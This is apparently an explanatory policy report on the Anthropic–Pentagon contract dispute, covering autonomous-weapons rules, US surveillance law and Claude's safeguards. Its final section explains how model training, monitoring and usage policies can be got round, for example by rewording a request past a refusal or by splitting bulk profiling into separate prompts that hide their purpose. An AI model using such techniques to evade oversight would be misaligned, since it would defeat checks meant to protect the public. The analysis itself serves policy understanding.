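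David Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering and, according to Futurism, called Amodei "woke". Amodei tried to repair the relationship. In October he published a reply to what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic and pointed to views he shared with Vice President JD Vance. In December he met Trump officials and several senators. His comments on the Minneapolis shootings in January cannot have helped relations. Seetharaman and colleagues wrote that the deaths had added to fears in Silicon Valley that the government might use the industry's tools for violence.

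Michael's view of Anthropic was partly political, at least by the summer of 2026. On the podcast he called it the "chosen one company" that had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, and said its people wanted to control the country's system of government. He was speaking after months of litigation, so he may not have held this view in December.

Politics probably made compromise harder, but it does not seem to have caused the disagreement. The Pentagon made its demand months before Amodei published his essay or spoke about Minneapolis, and it wanted the same terms from companies that got on well with the administration. No document made public so far shows that the quarrel over law enforcement led to the Pentagon's demand, though the coinciding dates in September suggest it might have.

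### What Reuters reported and what the court record showed

The emails and sworn statements that came out in court mostly support what anonymous sources told Reuters for its 29 January report. Reuters reported that Anthropic had raised concerns about spying on Americans and about weapons targeting without enough human oversight, and Amodei raised both in his emails. Reuters also reported that Pentagon officials claimed the right to use commercial AI regardless of a company's policy, as long as the use was legal under US law. That position matches Hegseth's order.

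The court record corrects the story in a few places and fills in a good deal that was missing:

| Point | Reuters, January 2026 | Court record |
|---|---|---|
| What the talks were about | Talks "under a contract worth up to $200 million" | Adding Claude to GenAI.mil |
| Origin of the demand | In line with the 9 January memorandum | Fall 2025, months before the memorandum |
| Anthropic's concessions | Not mentioned | It agreed to drop most restrictions and kept two |
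| The missile question | Not mentioned | Michael swore that Anthropic wanted a phone call, which the company denied |
| A way out | Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's cooperation | Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department leave |

The most important omission from the Reuters story is Anthropic's concessions. Someone who read only that story could have thought the company was defending all of its rules against the military, when it had already given up most of them. The date of the demand also matters, because it shows that Hegseth's memorandum hardened a position the department had held since the fall.

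Judge Lin called most of these facts undisputed, but she was describing only the evidence in her court. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026) explains that judges in Washington reached a very different conclusion about Anthropic in September, ruling that Hegseth had acted reasonably in treating Claude as a supply chain risk. The emails are the firmest evidence, since both men wrote them before the litigation began. The accounts of the 4 December meeting deserve more caution, because the people who gave them were already in a public fight.

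## What would "any lawful use" have allowed in weapons?

"Any lawful use" would have let the Pentagon put Claude into weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. No US statute bans such weapons. The Pentagon regulates them through Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials' approval for most of them and which it can waive or rewrite. Without Anthropic's restriction, the Pentagon alone would have decided whether to use Claude this way, subject to the law of war.

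There is no public sign that the Pentagon planned to use Claude in autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2026 that nobody outside the department knew of any leading AI model, including Claude, operating inside one.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version in force when the talks stalled, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack.

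A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track those targets, time the shot and steer toward them by itself. A missile is semi-autonomous if it homes in on a particular formation of enemy tanks that an officer has selected, but autonomous if the officer tells it to find and destroy any tank of a certain model, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

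The directive calls a weapon autonomous even if a supervisor can stop its attack, since it will fire unless somebody intervenes. The Congressional Research Service matches these categories to common terms in the debate: a person is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one, and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

In Anthropic's February statement, Amodei defined autonomous weapons more narrowly than the department did, as only those that take people out of the loop "entirely". A supervised weapon is therefore autonomous under the directive but may not have fallen under Anthropic's ban. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" in the company's terms does not make clear whether the ban covered supervised weapons. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned that people routinely confuse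 these categories and that the term "autonomous weapons" has "no settled meaning".

### What the directive requires

The central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot, though many people think it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS about the earlier version of the policy, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person can exercise judgment earlier, when assessing the situation and deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An officer with good reason to think that only enemy warships are in a stretch of sea might satisfy the rule by launching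 a weapon that then finds a ship to attack on its own.

The directive does not specify how much judgment is "appropriate". *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, criticized both the 2012 and 2023 versions for this. The vagueness lets the department treat a missile interceptor differently from a weapon that seeks out people, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to say that a given weapon breaks the rule.

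The senior review is the firmer safeguard. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before troops can use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Emil Michael held the research and engineering post, so he would have helped decide whether an autonomous weapon built on Claude could enter development.

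The reviewers have to check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

Several kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
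- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, with the same limit
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

They must still go through testing and legal review. For everything else, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive also excludes cyber operations, so it would not cover an AI agent that chose and attacked computer networks by itself.

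It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.

### A policy the department can change

A deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 version, and a later deputy secretary could replace it without a vote in Congress. Congress has mainly required information, through two laws that give it no veto. Since late 2023, the secretary has had to tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. A later law requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

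On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and no revised text appears to be public.

Trump's order also requires the update to be consistent with the government's duty to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. The order calls for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing, but it puts the government in charge of both. A supplier's ban on autonomous weapons would be difficult to reconcile with the order.

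Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the department that June to ask whether 90 days left enough time to study the risks. His first question was how the new version would prevent friendly fire against US troops. He also warned that an adversary might trigger an accident in a system the military had fielded too quickly, hoping a host country would then restrict American bases or flights.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on 10 June that would make the review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the department would have to track failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate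 a nuclear weapon. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons, though, and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

As a contract term, "any lawful use" is broader than "any use the current directive permits". If the Pentagon had waived the review or loosened the directive, the new use would still have been lawful, and Anthropic would have had no grounds under the contract to object.

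### What the law of war requires

The law of war, also called the law of armed conflict, binds the military whatever a contract or directive says. Under the three principles most relevant here, attackers must distinguish between military targets and civilians, must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is what they think it is.

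These duties fall on people, such as the commander who launches a weapon, rather than on the weapon itself. The directive likewise requires those who authorize, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use them "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

None of these principles forbids a machine from selecting a target, and none sets an acceptable error rate. A commander who knew that a weapon could not tell soldiers from civilians could not lawfully use it in a town. The law is much less clear about a weapon that is right most of the time but fails in ways nobody can predict. If Claude was as unreliable as Amodei believed, some of the uses he wanted to forbid might already have been illegal. But under the "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's lawyers and commanders would have made that judgment, and Anthropic would have had no say.

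### One attack in six steps

Suppose an army unit is looking for a truck that fires missiles. A drone photographs something under trees, and the unit has to decide what it is and whether to strike it. The table divides the attack into six steps. The entries for Anthropic follow Amodei's February definition.

| Step | What a language model could do | Anthropic's restriction | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
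| Detect | Flag the drone's report as unusual | Allowed | Does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon |
| Classify | Compare it with earlier reports and conclude that the object is probably a launcher | Allowed | Same |
| Nominate a target | Put the launcher on a target list and suggest a weapon | Allowed, if a person then decides | Same, but if a weapon system does this and an operator selects the target, it is semi-autonomous |
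| Approve | Summarize the evidence for an officer, or decide in the officer's place | Summary allowed; replacing the officer forbidden if a lethal attack follows automatically | If no operator selects the target, the weapon is autonomous and needs senior review unless exempt |
| Fire | Send the launch command or help guide the weapon | Allowed if a person chose the target | Applies |
| Assess | Study new images and judge whether the strike worked | Allowed, unless the answer sets off another strike with no person involved | Applies if the answer sets off another strike |

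Anthropic allowed each of these steps individually but forbade combining them so that a machine both chose the target and attacked it. As long as an officer made the decision at the fourth step, Claude could do most of the work before and after. Target nomination was therefore allowed, and the armed forces later used Claude through Palantir's targeting software in the war with Iran.

The directive has a gap in the same place. It requires rigorous testing of any weapon that contains AI, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific tests for it. But that description does fit a program that recommends targets from outside the weapon. Such a program can shape an attack as much as the missile's own software does, yet the senior reviewers may never see it.

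Critics think the line is thin because an officer who approves a nomination may know little about the target beyond what the software shows. If a system nominated 1,000 targets in a day and one officer reviewed them all over 24 hours without a break, each would get about 86 seconds. The officer would formally be in the loop, but in many cases the software's list would already have effectively determined the outcome.

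CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software that links these steps as a weapon system. The House version of the defense bill would address the same problem by requiring the Pentagon to write guidelines. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that these would cover AI that supports or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force, including software that develops targets or recommends attacks. Gallego's question about friendly fire covered both targeting recommendations and weapons.

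The critics are right that human approval can become a formality, and Anthropic's restriction would not have prevented that. But it would have kept an officer involved who could notice that the "launcher" was parked beside a school, ask for another photograph, or refuse, and who could answer for the decision afterward. A restriction that also covered target nomination would have been safer in theory, but it would have ruled out much of what the military was already doing with Claude.

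### Is Claude reliable enough?

Anthropic doubted that Claude was reliable enough to act without a person to catch its mistakes. In an autonomous weapon, those mistakes could kill civilians or American troops.

Amodei also said that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on for the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). A lack of judgment is harder to fix than the misreading of a photograph. A soldier may hold fire because something about a scene seems wrong, even when the target matches the description. Michael publicly responded by calling Amodei a liar who wanted personal control of the military, which did not address whether the models worked.

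The department's rules give Anthropic some support. The directive calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, while the government's lawyers described Claude and its rivals as "black box" models. Before fielding a weapon, the department must also show that it can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that nobody can update Claude like ordinary software, and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. Engineers could perhaps meet the requirement by changing the software around the model, but a weapon that let Claude choose its targets might still have had trouble passing the Pentagon's review.

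Direct evidence is scarce because no such weapon is publicly known to exist, but wargames offer some indirect evidence. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, play national leaders against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. This result is worrying for anyone who would let a model make such decisions, and it supports Amodei's concern about judgment. It is much weaker evidence of whether a model can tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck. The models were also playing a game with no lives at risk, and newer models have since replaced all three.

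### The Pentagon's replies

One reply is that testing weapons is the military's job. The directive requires realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and the department, unlike Anthropic, has test ranges, classified data and combat experience. It already tests Claude for other purposes. The district court found that the department and the cloud companies evaluate each new version before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

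This is a good argument for letting the department make the final decision, provided it does the testing well, but there were reasons to doubt that it would. The office that oversees operational testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate committee wanted to give it more work on autonomous weapons. In January, Hegseth had told his leaders to worry more about moving slowly than about imperfect alignment. Anthropic also knew things about Claude's failures that a tester might miss, but it said in February that the department had not accepted its offer to help with reliability.

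The two sides may also have had different standards. The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. A commander might accept a system that makes mistakes if a tired crew would make more. Anthropic never published an error rate it would have accepted, so the department had no clear way to satisfy the company.

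Another reply is that law and policy already limit what the military can do. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons and called the clause a "simple, common-sense request", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The directive does constrain the military, and more strictly than many news stories implied. But Parnell was describing what the department intended at the time, and a contract has to cover what the department might want later. If its leaders expected to keep the existing safeguards, they could have offered to write them into the agreement without giving up much.

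The Pentagon's most persuasive reply was that a person might not have time to approve every shot against incoming missiles or a large drone attack. The directive exempts many defensive weapons from senior review for this reason, and Michael's example of a drone swarm fits the exemption almost exactly. His example of a hypersonic missile fits less well if the target is an American city, because the exemption is for "local defense" of bases, vehicles and ships.

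Still, the example is weak evidence that the Pentagon needed Claude for this. The Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to track and fire at incoming missiles automatically since 1980, without a language model. A system built for that one task is probably faster and easier to test than a model trained mainly on text. The need for speed was a good reason for an exception, which Anthropic said its drafts allowed, but a weaker reason to remove the whole restriction.

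### The Geneva agreement

International law may eventually impose some of the limits that Anthropic tried to set by contract. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

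Unlike a nonbinding text, a binding treaty that the United States joined would make fewer uses lawful, so an "any lawful use" clause would permit less than it would have in January.

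## What would "any lawful use" have allowed in surveillance of Americans?

"Any lawful use" would have let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze records of Americans' movements and web browsing that it buys from data brokers without a warrant. It would also have let analysts run Claude over Americans' messages that intelligence agencies pick up while spying on foreigners. US law limits how agencies obtain information about Americans, but puts few limits on how they may use computers to analyze it afterward.

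### Records that a company holds

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge should grant only if there is good reason to expect evidence where they want to search. The amendment usually applies only if the government intrudes on something a person can reasonably expect to keep private.

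In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people lose their expectation of privacy in some records they share with a company, a rule lawyers call the third-party doctrine. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned a bank customer's checks and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned the phone numbers a person had dialed. Applied strictly to smartphones, the doctrine would remove constitutional protection from most of what people do on them, since nearly every app sends data to a company.

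The Court refused to go that far in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that obtaining seven days of a phone's location records from a wireless carrier is a search, so the government generally needs a warrant. The Court reasoned that these records reveal nearly everywhere a person goes and that people cannot realistically avoid creating them.

*Carpenter* was the leading case when the talks with Anthropic stalled. Five months later, the U.S. Supreme Court extended it to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained two hours of a suspect's location history from Google, which recorded the phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters. The Court ruled that obtaining this history was also a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that access to such a database gives the government a "virtual panopticon", a reference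 to a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate at any time.

### Data that the government buys

In both cases, the police used legal orders to make a company hand over records. The Court did not say what rule applies when an agency buys them.

Data brokers collect information from phone apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records, and sell it to anyone from advertisers to governments. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), two groups that supported Anthropic in the Washington appeals court, listed several purchases by the Pentagon in ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026):

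- The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from US smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only the agency's own approval to search the data.
- Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), Cyber Command and three other parts of the department bought access to "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits.

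Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that several military branches bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

No federal statute clearly forbids these purchases. The 1986 Stored Communications Act restricts what the government can demand from phone and internet companies but does not cover data brokers. The department says the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main law on spying inside the United States, does not cover purchases either.

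The Defense Intelligence Agency has called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that does not apply to bought data. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, has suggested other arguments: that intelligence work may serve a special need that ordinary policing does not, and that a company holding data may be able to consent to its sale without asking the people the data describes.

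*Chatrie* makes these arguments harder to defend. Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that it would make little sense for this protection to disappear because the government paid for the data. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for different reasons, regarded the location history as Chatrie's property, partly because Google's terms called it "your" information. If so, a broker's consent to a sale might count for less, though this argument would be harder to make if an app's terms allowed it to sell the data.

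But Laperruque and Ringrose expect agencies to keep buying data and to justify it with other arguments. People can rarely challenge purchases they do not know about, and a case can take years. The *Chatrie* ruling came seven years after the police obtained the warrant. The House passed a bill in 2024 to ban many such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up.

### Americans' messages in foreign intelligence

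Intelligence agencies also collect information under *Executive Order 12333*, which the White House issued in 1981. They may collect, keep and share information about "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, only under procedures that the head of the agency or department sets and the attorney general approves. The executive branch therefore both writes and approves these rules.

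The NSA conducts surveillance abroad without warrants under Executive Order 12333. This surveillance collects many Americans' communications because their data often travels through other countries or is stored there. The ACLU and CDT cite a 2013 news report that the agency was gathering nearly 5 billion records a day on the locations of cell phones, including some belonging to Americans.

Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let the government use US communications companies to target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. A special court instead reviews the rules for the whole program, for up to a year at a time. The program has nearly 300,000 targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including messages between those targets and Americans. Agencies keep those messages for years, and analysts can search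 them without a warrant.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after the House failed to extend it, but surveillance under it continued. Lawmakers and congressional aides said the court had approved another year of it in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in force until they expire. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) puts the end date in March 2027. If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need an individual order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

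Anthropic may not have objected to most of this work. The ACLU and CDT cite a New York Times report that the company had not opposed using its models on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Both groups regard the searches of Americans' messages as a serious intrusion, so Anthropic's ban was probably narrower than the one they would have written.

### The Pentagon's own rules

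Under a 2016 manual, the department's intelligence units may intentionally collect "publicly available" information about a US person if they reasonably believe it is necessary for one of their assigned functions. The manual's definition of that term includes information that anyone can get "by subscription or purchase", which could include much of what data brokers sell.

The manual did tighten the rule on when information counts as "collected". Under the old version, that happened only once the department officially accepted the information for use. The Department of Defense (2016) explained in a fact sheet that collection now happens "upon receipt", so protections for Americans apply as soon as the data arrives. That makes it harder for a unit to store data for years while claiming it has not collected any.

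But the ACLU and CDT point to a possible gap. A unit that buys a worldwide dataset to find foreigners may decide that it did not collect the Americans' records "intentionally", even though the dataset would predictably include them.

A 2024 policy for all intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercial data, but it does not list location data as sensitive. Just Security notes that each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information or reveals their "pattern of life" (routines and habits). In June 2026, Trump's national security memorandum on AI replaced the safeguards President Biden had issued for such uses. It requires AI to comply with privacy law and civil liberties but does not specify how.

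### What counts as mass surveillance

US law has no settled definition of "mass surveillance". According to Just Security, the Pentagon says that buying data about large numbers of Americans does not count. But Amodei cited combining such data into profiles as a main example of the danger. The department could therefore promise to obey the law, and even not to conduct mass surveillance, and still do what Amodei wanted to prevent.

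The table compares four uses under the law as it stood in January 2026.

| Use of Claude | Was it lawful? | Was it mass surveillance? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze a month of location records that police forced a phone company to hand over for everyone in a city, without a warrant | No, except perhaps in an emergency | Yes, on almost any definition |
| Profile a million Americans from purchased data | Yes, in the government's view | No to the Pentagon, yes to Amodei |
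| Search messages collected under Section 702 for an American's name | Yes, under the program's rules | No to the government; civil liberties groups object |
| Read the messages of one suspected spy under a court order | Yes | No |

The two sides' contract language mattered most for the purchased data. But Anthropic's phrase was vague too, because it did not specify how many people an agency would have to watch before surveillance became "mass", or whether it mattered if the agency was looking for foreigners. No agreed definition appears to be public.

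### A profile of a million people

A rough calculation helps to test Amodei's claim that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

Suppose an agency buys 30 days of location and browsing records for a million Americans. It wants a page or two on each person, covering where they live, work and worship, whom they seem to know, and what they read. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

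- **The data.** Each phone records its position 720 times a day, as Google's service did in *Chatrie*. Ordinary software reduces this to 10 stops a day. Each person also visits 100 web pages a day, so there are 3,300 records per person.
- **The analysts.** An analyst needs four hours to study the records and write a profile, costs $75 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year.
- **The model.** AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word. Each record takes 15 tokens, the instructions take 500 and the finished profile takes 1,000.
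- **The price.** A cheap model costs $1 per million tokens it reads and $5 per million it writes. An expensive one costs ten times as much. These are round guesses for late 2026, and a model on a classified network could cost more.

The analysts would need 4 million hours, or 2,000 people working for a year, at a cost of $300 million. The model would read about 50 billion tokens and write 1 billion, which would cost $55,000 to $550,000, or about 6 to 55 cents per person profiled. If each profile took a minute, 1,000 copies of the model running at once would finish in about 17 hours.

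The conclusion does not depend much on the exact numbers. If an analyst needed only 15 minutes per person, the job would still cost almost $19 million, about 34 times as much as using the expensive model. Brokers' location data may also be patchier than Google's, which would make the profiles less complete but no more expensive.

During the Vietnam War, an Army program called CONUS Intel monitored civil rights groups, antiwar demonstrators and women's organizations. Just Security says it had about 1,500 agents and files on at least 100,000 people. At that rate, a million files would have taken 15,000 agents. A program that large would be expensive and hard to keep secret, while a few engineers could run an AI model.

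Anthropic was therefore right that AI removes a practical limit that people had relied on but never written into law. The Supreme Court has recognized that cheap tracking can threaten privacy in ways that following someone by car did not, but it has applied that reasoning only to how the government gets data. Neither the Court nor Congress has set a comparable limit on how an agency may analyze data it already has.

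The claim is less convincing if it means AI created the problem. Agencies were buying Americans' data years before Claude existed, and they already used software such as Palantir's Gotham to link records from different sources. A law requiring a warrant to buy the data would also protect people from AI analysis of it, even if the law didn't mention AI.

### Can a language model identify people?

Older software usually links records by a shared detail, such as a name or phone number. A language model can also link them by what a person wrote and how they wrote it. Just Security summarizes recent experiments in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles. Agents also identified some participants in published interviews after the publisher had removed identifying details. In other studies, models accurately inferred people's political views and demographic characteristics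 from text that mentioned neither.

These results make it plausible that an analyst could use a model to list people likely to attend a protest, one of the uses Just Security has raised concerns about. But the experiments used text, which often contains more clues to a person's identity and opinions than a record of places and websites visited, so they do not show how accurately a model would profile a million people from brokers' data.

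An agency might not need a language model to identify the phones' owners, however. A federal appeals court observed in 2021 that a few points from someone's location history are almost always enough to identify them. A phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday probably belongs to someone who lives and works at those addresses. A model could then read the person's browsing records and write a plausible account of their beliefs, health or friendships.

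It could also be wrong. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent. Even a much more reliable system would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose 100 of the million people are foreign spies, and a model finds all of them but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 9,999 innocent people, so only about one in 101 people on the list would be a spy.

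An analyst might trust the list anyway, or worry more about missing a spy than about investigating an innocent person. People on the list could face extra questioning at the border or end up on a watchlist that is very hard to get off. This partly supports Anthropic's concern about reliability.

### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, like Parnell, said that the law already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. He added that Pentagon policy did too, so no further restriction was needed. In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's technology for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law.

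Daniels may well be right, and no public evidence shows that the department planned to profile Americans with Claude. But the official assurance covers only what the Pentagon regards as mass surveillance. If that does not include using purchased data, the assurance does not address Amodei's main concern.

The ACLU and CDT also question how much the word "lawful" protects people when government lawyers can interpret the law in secret. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress let the government demand business records that were "relevant" to certain investigations. Officials secretly interpreted this to cover records of almost every phone call to, from or within the United States, and the NSA collected them for nearly a decade. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents. Congress later ended the program, but people who suspect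 an agency is watching them still struggle to sue, because they usually cannot prove it and the government can invoke state secrets.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he gave one reason for the Pentagon to refuse a clause banning mass surveillance even if it did not want to conduct any. According to an account that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

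The missing definition gave the department another reason for caution. A unit that used Claude on a purchased dataset might not know whether it had broken the contract, especially if it was looking for foreigners and the dataset also contained Americans. The department therefore had good reason to ask for a more precise clause. The two sides could have agreed, for example, that Claude would not profile Americans in bulk from purchased data without a court order. This would have hardly limited the department if it had no plans to do such profiling. OpenAI has since said that its own Pentagon deal bans mass domestic surveillance, though that ban also depends on how the term is defined.

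Officials may also have wanted to keep the option of using AI to analyze purchased data about Americans, but the public record is inconclusive.

### The civil liberties groups' brief

In a brief submitted to the appeals court on 16 March, the ACLU and CDT argued mainly that "all lawful uses" gives Americans too little protection because the law has too many gaps. They made no argument about autonomous weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* reported that employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic, writing in their own brief that current AI "should not be available for domestic mass surveillance". MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) reported that the ACLU and other groups repeated the surveillance argument in the San Francisco case in June.

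The department took no position on whether the appeals court should accept the ACLU and CDT's brief. According to Anthropic, no outside group had filed a brief supporting the government by 22 April. The closest thing to a public reply is the Pentagon's general assurance that existing rules already prohibit mass surveillance.

The government could have pointed out that many of the brief's examples come from immigration and law enforcement agencies, whose work a Pentagon contract would not have covered. It could also have noted that the brief's descriptions of several NSA programs come from news reports more than ten years old, and the agency's practices may have changed since then. The groups' claims about data purchases are better supported. In December 2023 Ronald Moultrie, then the under secretary of defense for intelligence, confirmed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that the Pentagon's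 intelligence units buy location data from phones inside the United States.

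## Were the safeguards in the contract or in the model?

The two restrictions were in the contract. Anthropic had no software that could stop the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests, and a new contract would not have changed that training. Claude could still have refused some of the Pentagon's requests even if both restrictions had been removed.

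### Three layers on the commercial version

Anthropic protects the ordinary commercial version of Claude with training, real-time monitoring and a usage policy.

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, first to make the model better at predicting text, and later to make it more likely to give the kinds of answers its developer wants. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that, because of this later training, Claude will not help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons and follows the broader principles in its constitution. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said those principles include "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance" and respecting privacy and political freedom. Engineers cannot open the file and delete a rule,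 because the behavior depends on many weights at once.

Monitoring uses software outside the model to look for harmful activity as it happens, and the software can sometimes intervene. The usage policy depends on customers honoring it.

Suppose a commercial customer asks for help growing a dangerous virus. Claude's training should make it refuse. If the customer finds a wording that gets past the training, the monitoring software may catch and block the exchange. If that fails too, the customer has still broken the usage policy, and Anthropic can close the account once it finds out.

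### What is left on Claude Gov

Anthropic trained Claude Gov to do national security work that the commercial model might refuse. In her March ruling, which a user of the forum LessWrong reposted as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, Judge Lin gave the example of analyzing documents marked "Top Secret". But training still shapes Claude Gov's answers, and there seems to be no public list of what it refuses.

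The monitoring is much weaker than on the commercial version. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the software gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but it cannot block anything or change Claude's behavior. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Anthropic cannot check whether anyone obeys the looser usage policy for Claude Gov because it cannot see the department's prompts. It would learn of a violation only if somebody told it or reporters found out. This may be why an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about the raid on Maduro.

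Anthropic probably could not have enforced the two restrictions very well through training. An agency profiling a million Americans could give each person's records to Claude in a separate prompt, and no single prompt would reveal that there were others. If a drone's software uses Claude to check whether a photograph shows a missile launcher, the prompt looks the same whether an officer will read the answer or a weapon will fire based on it. Claude might refuse if it were told what its answer was for, but the people who build the system decide how much to tell it.

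Claude's training could still interfere with individual tasks. Anthropic teaches Claude to respect privacy, so it might conceivably refuse to help an analyst with a lawful reason to map one American's contacts, even if the contract allowed the work. That gave the Pentagon a reason to care about the model as well as the contract.

### Would the Pentagon have needed Anthropic's engineers?

Reuters' sources said in January that the Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's staff to retool the models. That depends on whether the Pentagon wanted to remove the safeguards in the contract or those in the model.

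| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | Removing it from Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes Claude refuse some requests | Causes fewer refusals | Train a new model, test it and replace the old one |
| Monitoring | Can detect harmful activity and intervene | Records risk scores only | Switch off the recording, which would not change Claude's answers |
| Usage policy | Bans a longer list of uses | Bans fewer uses, including the two in dispute | Agree on a new contract |

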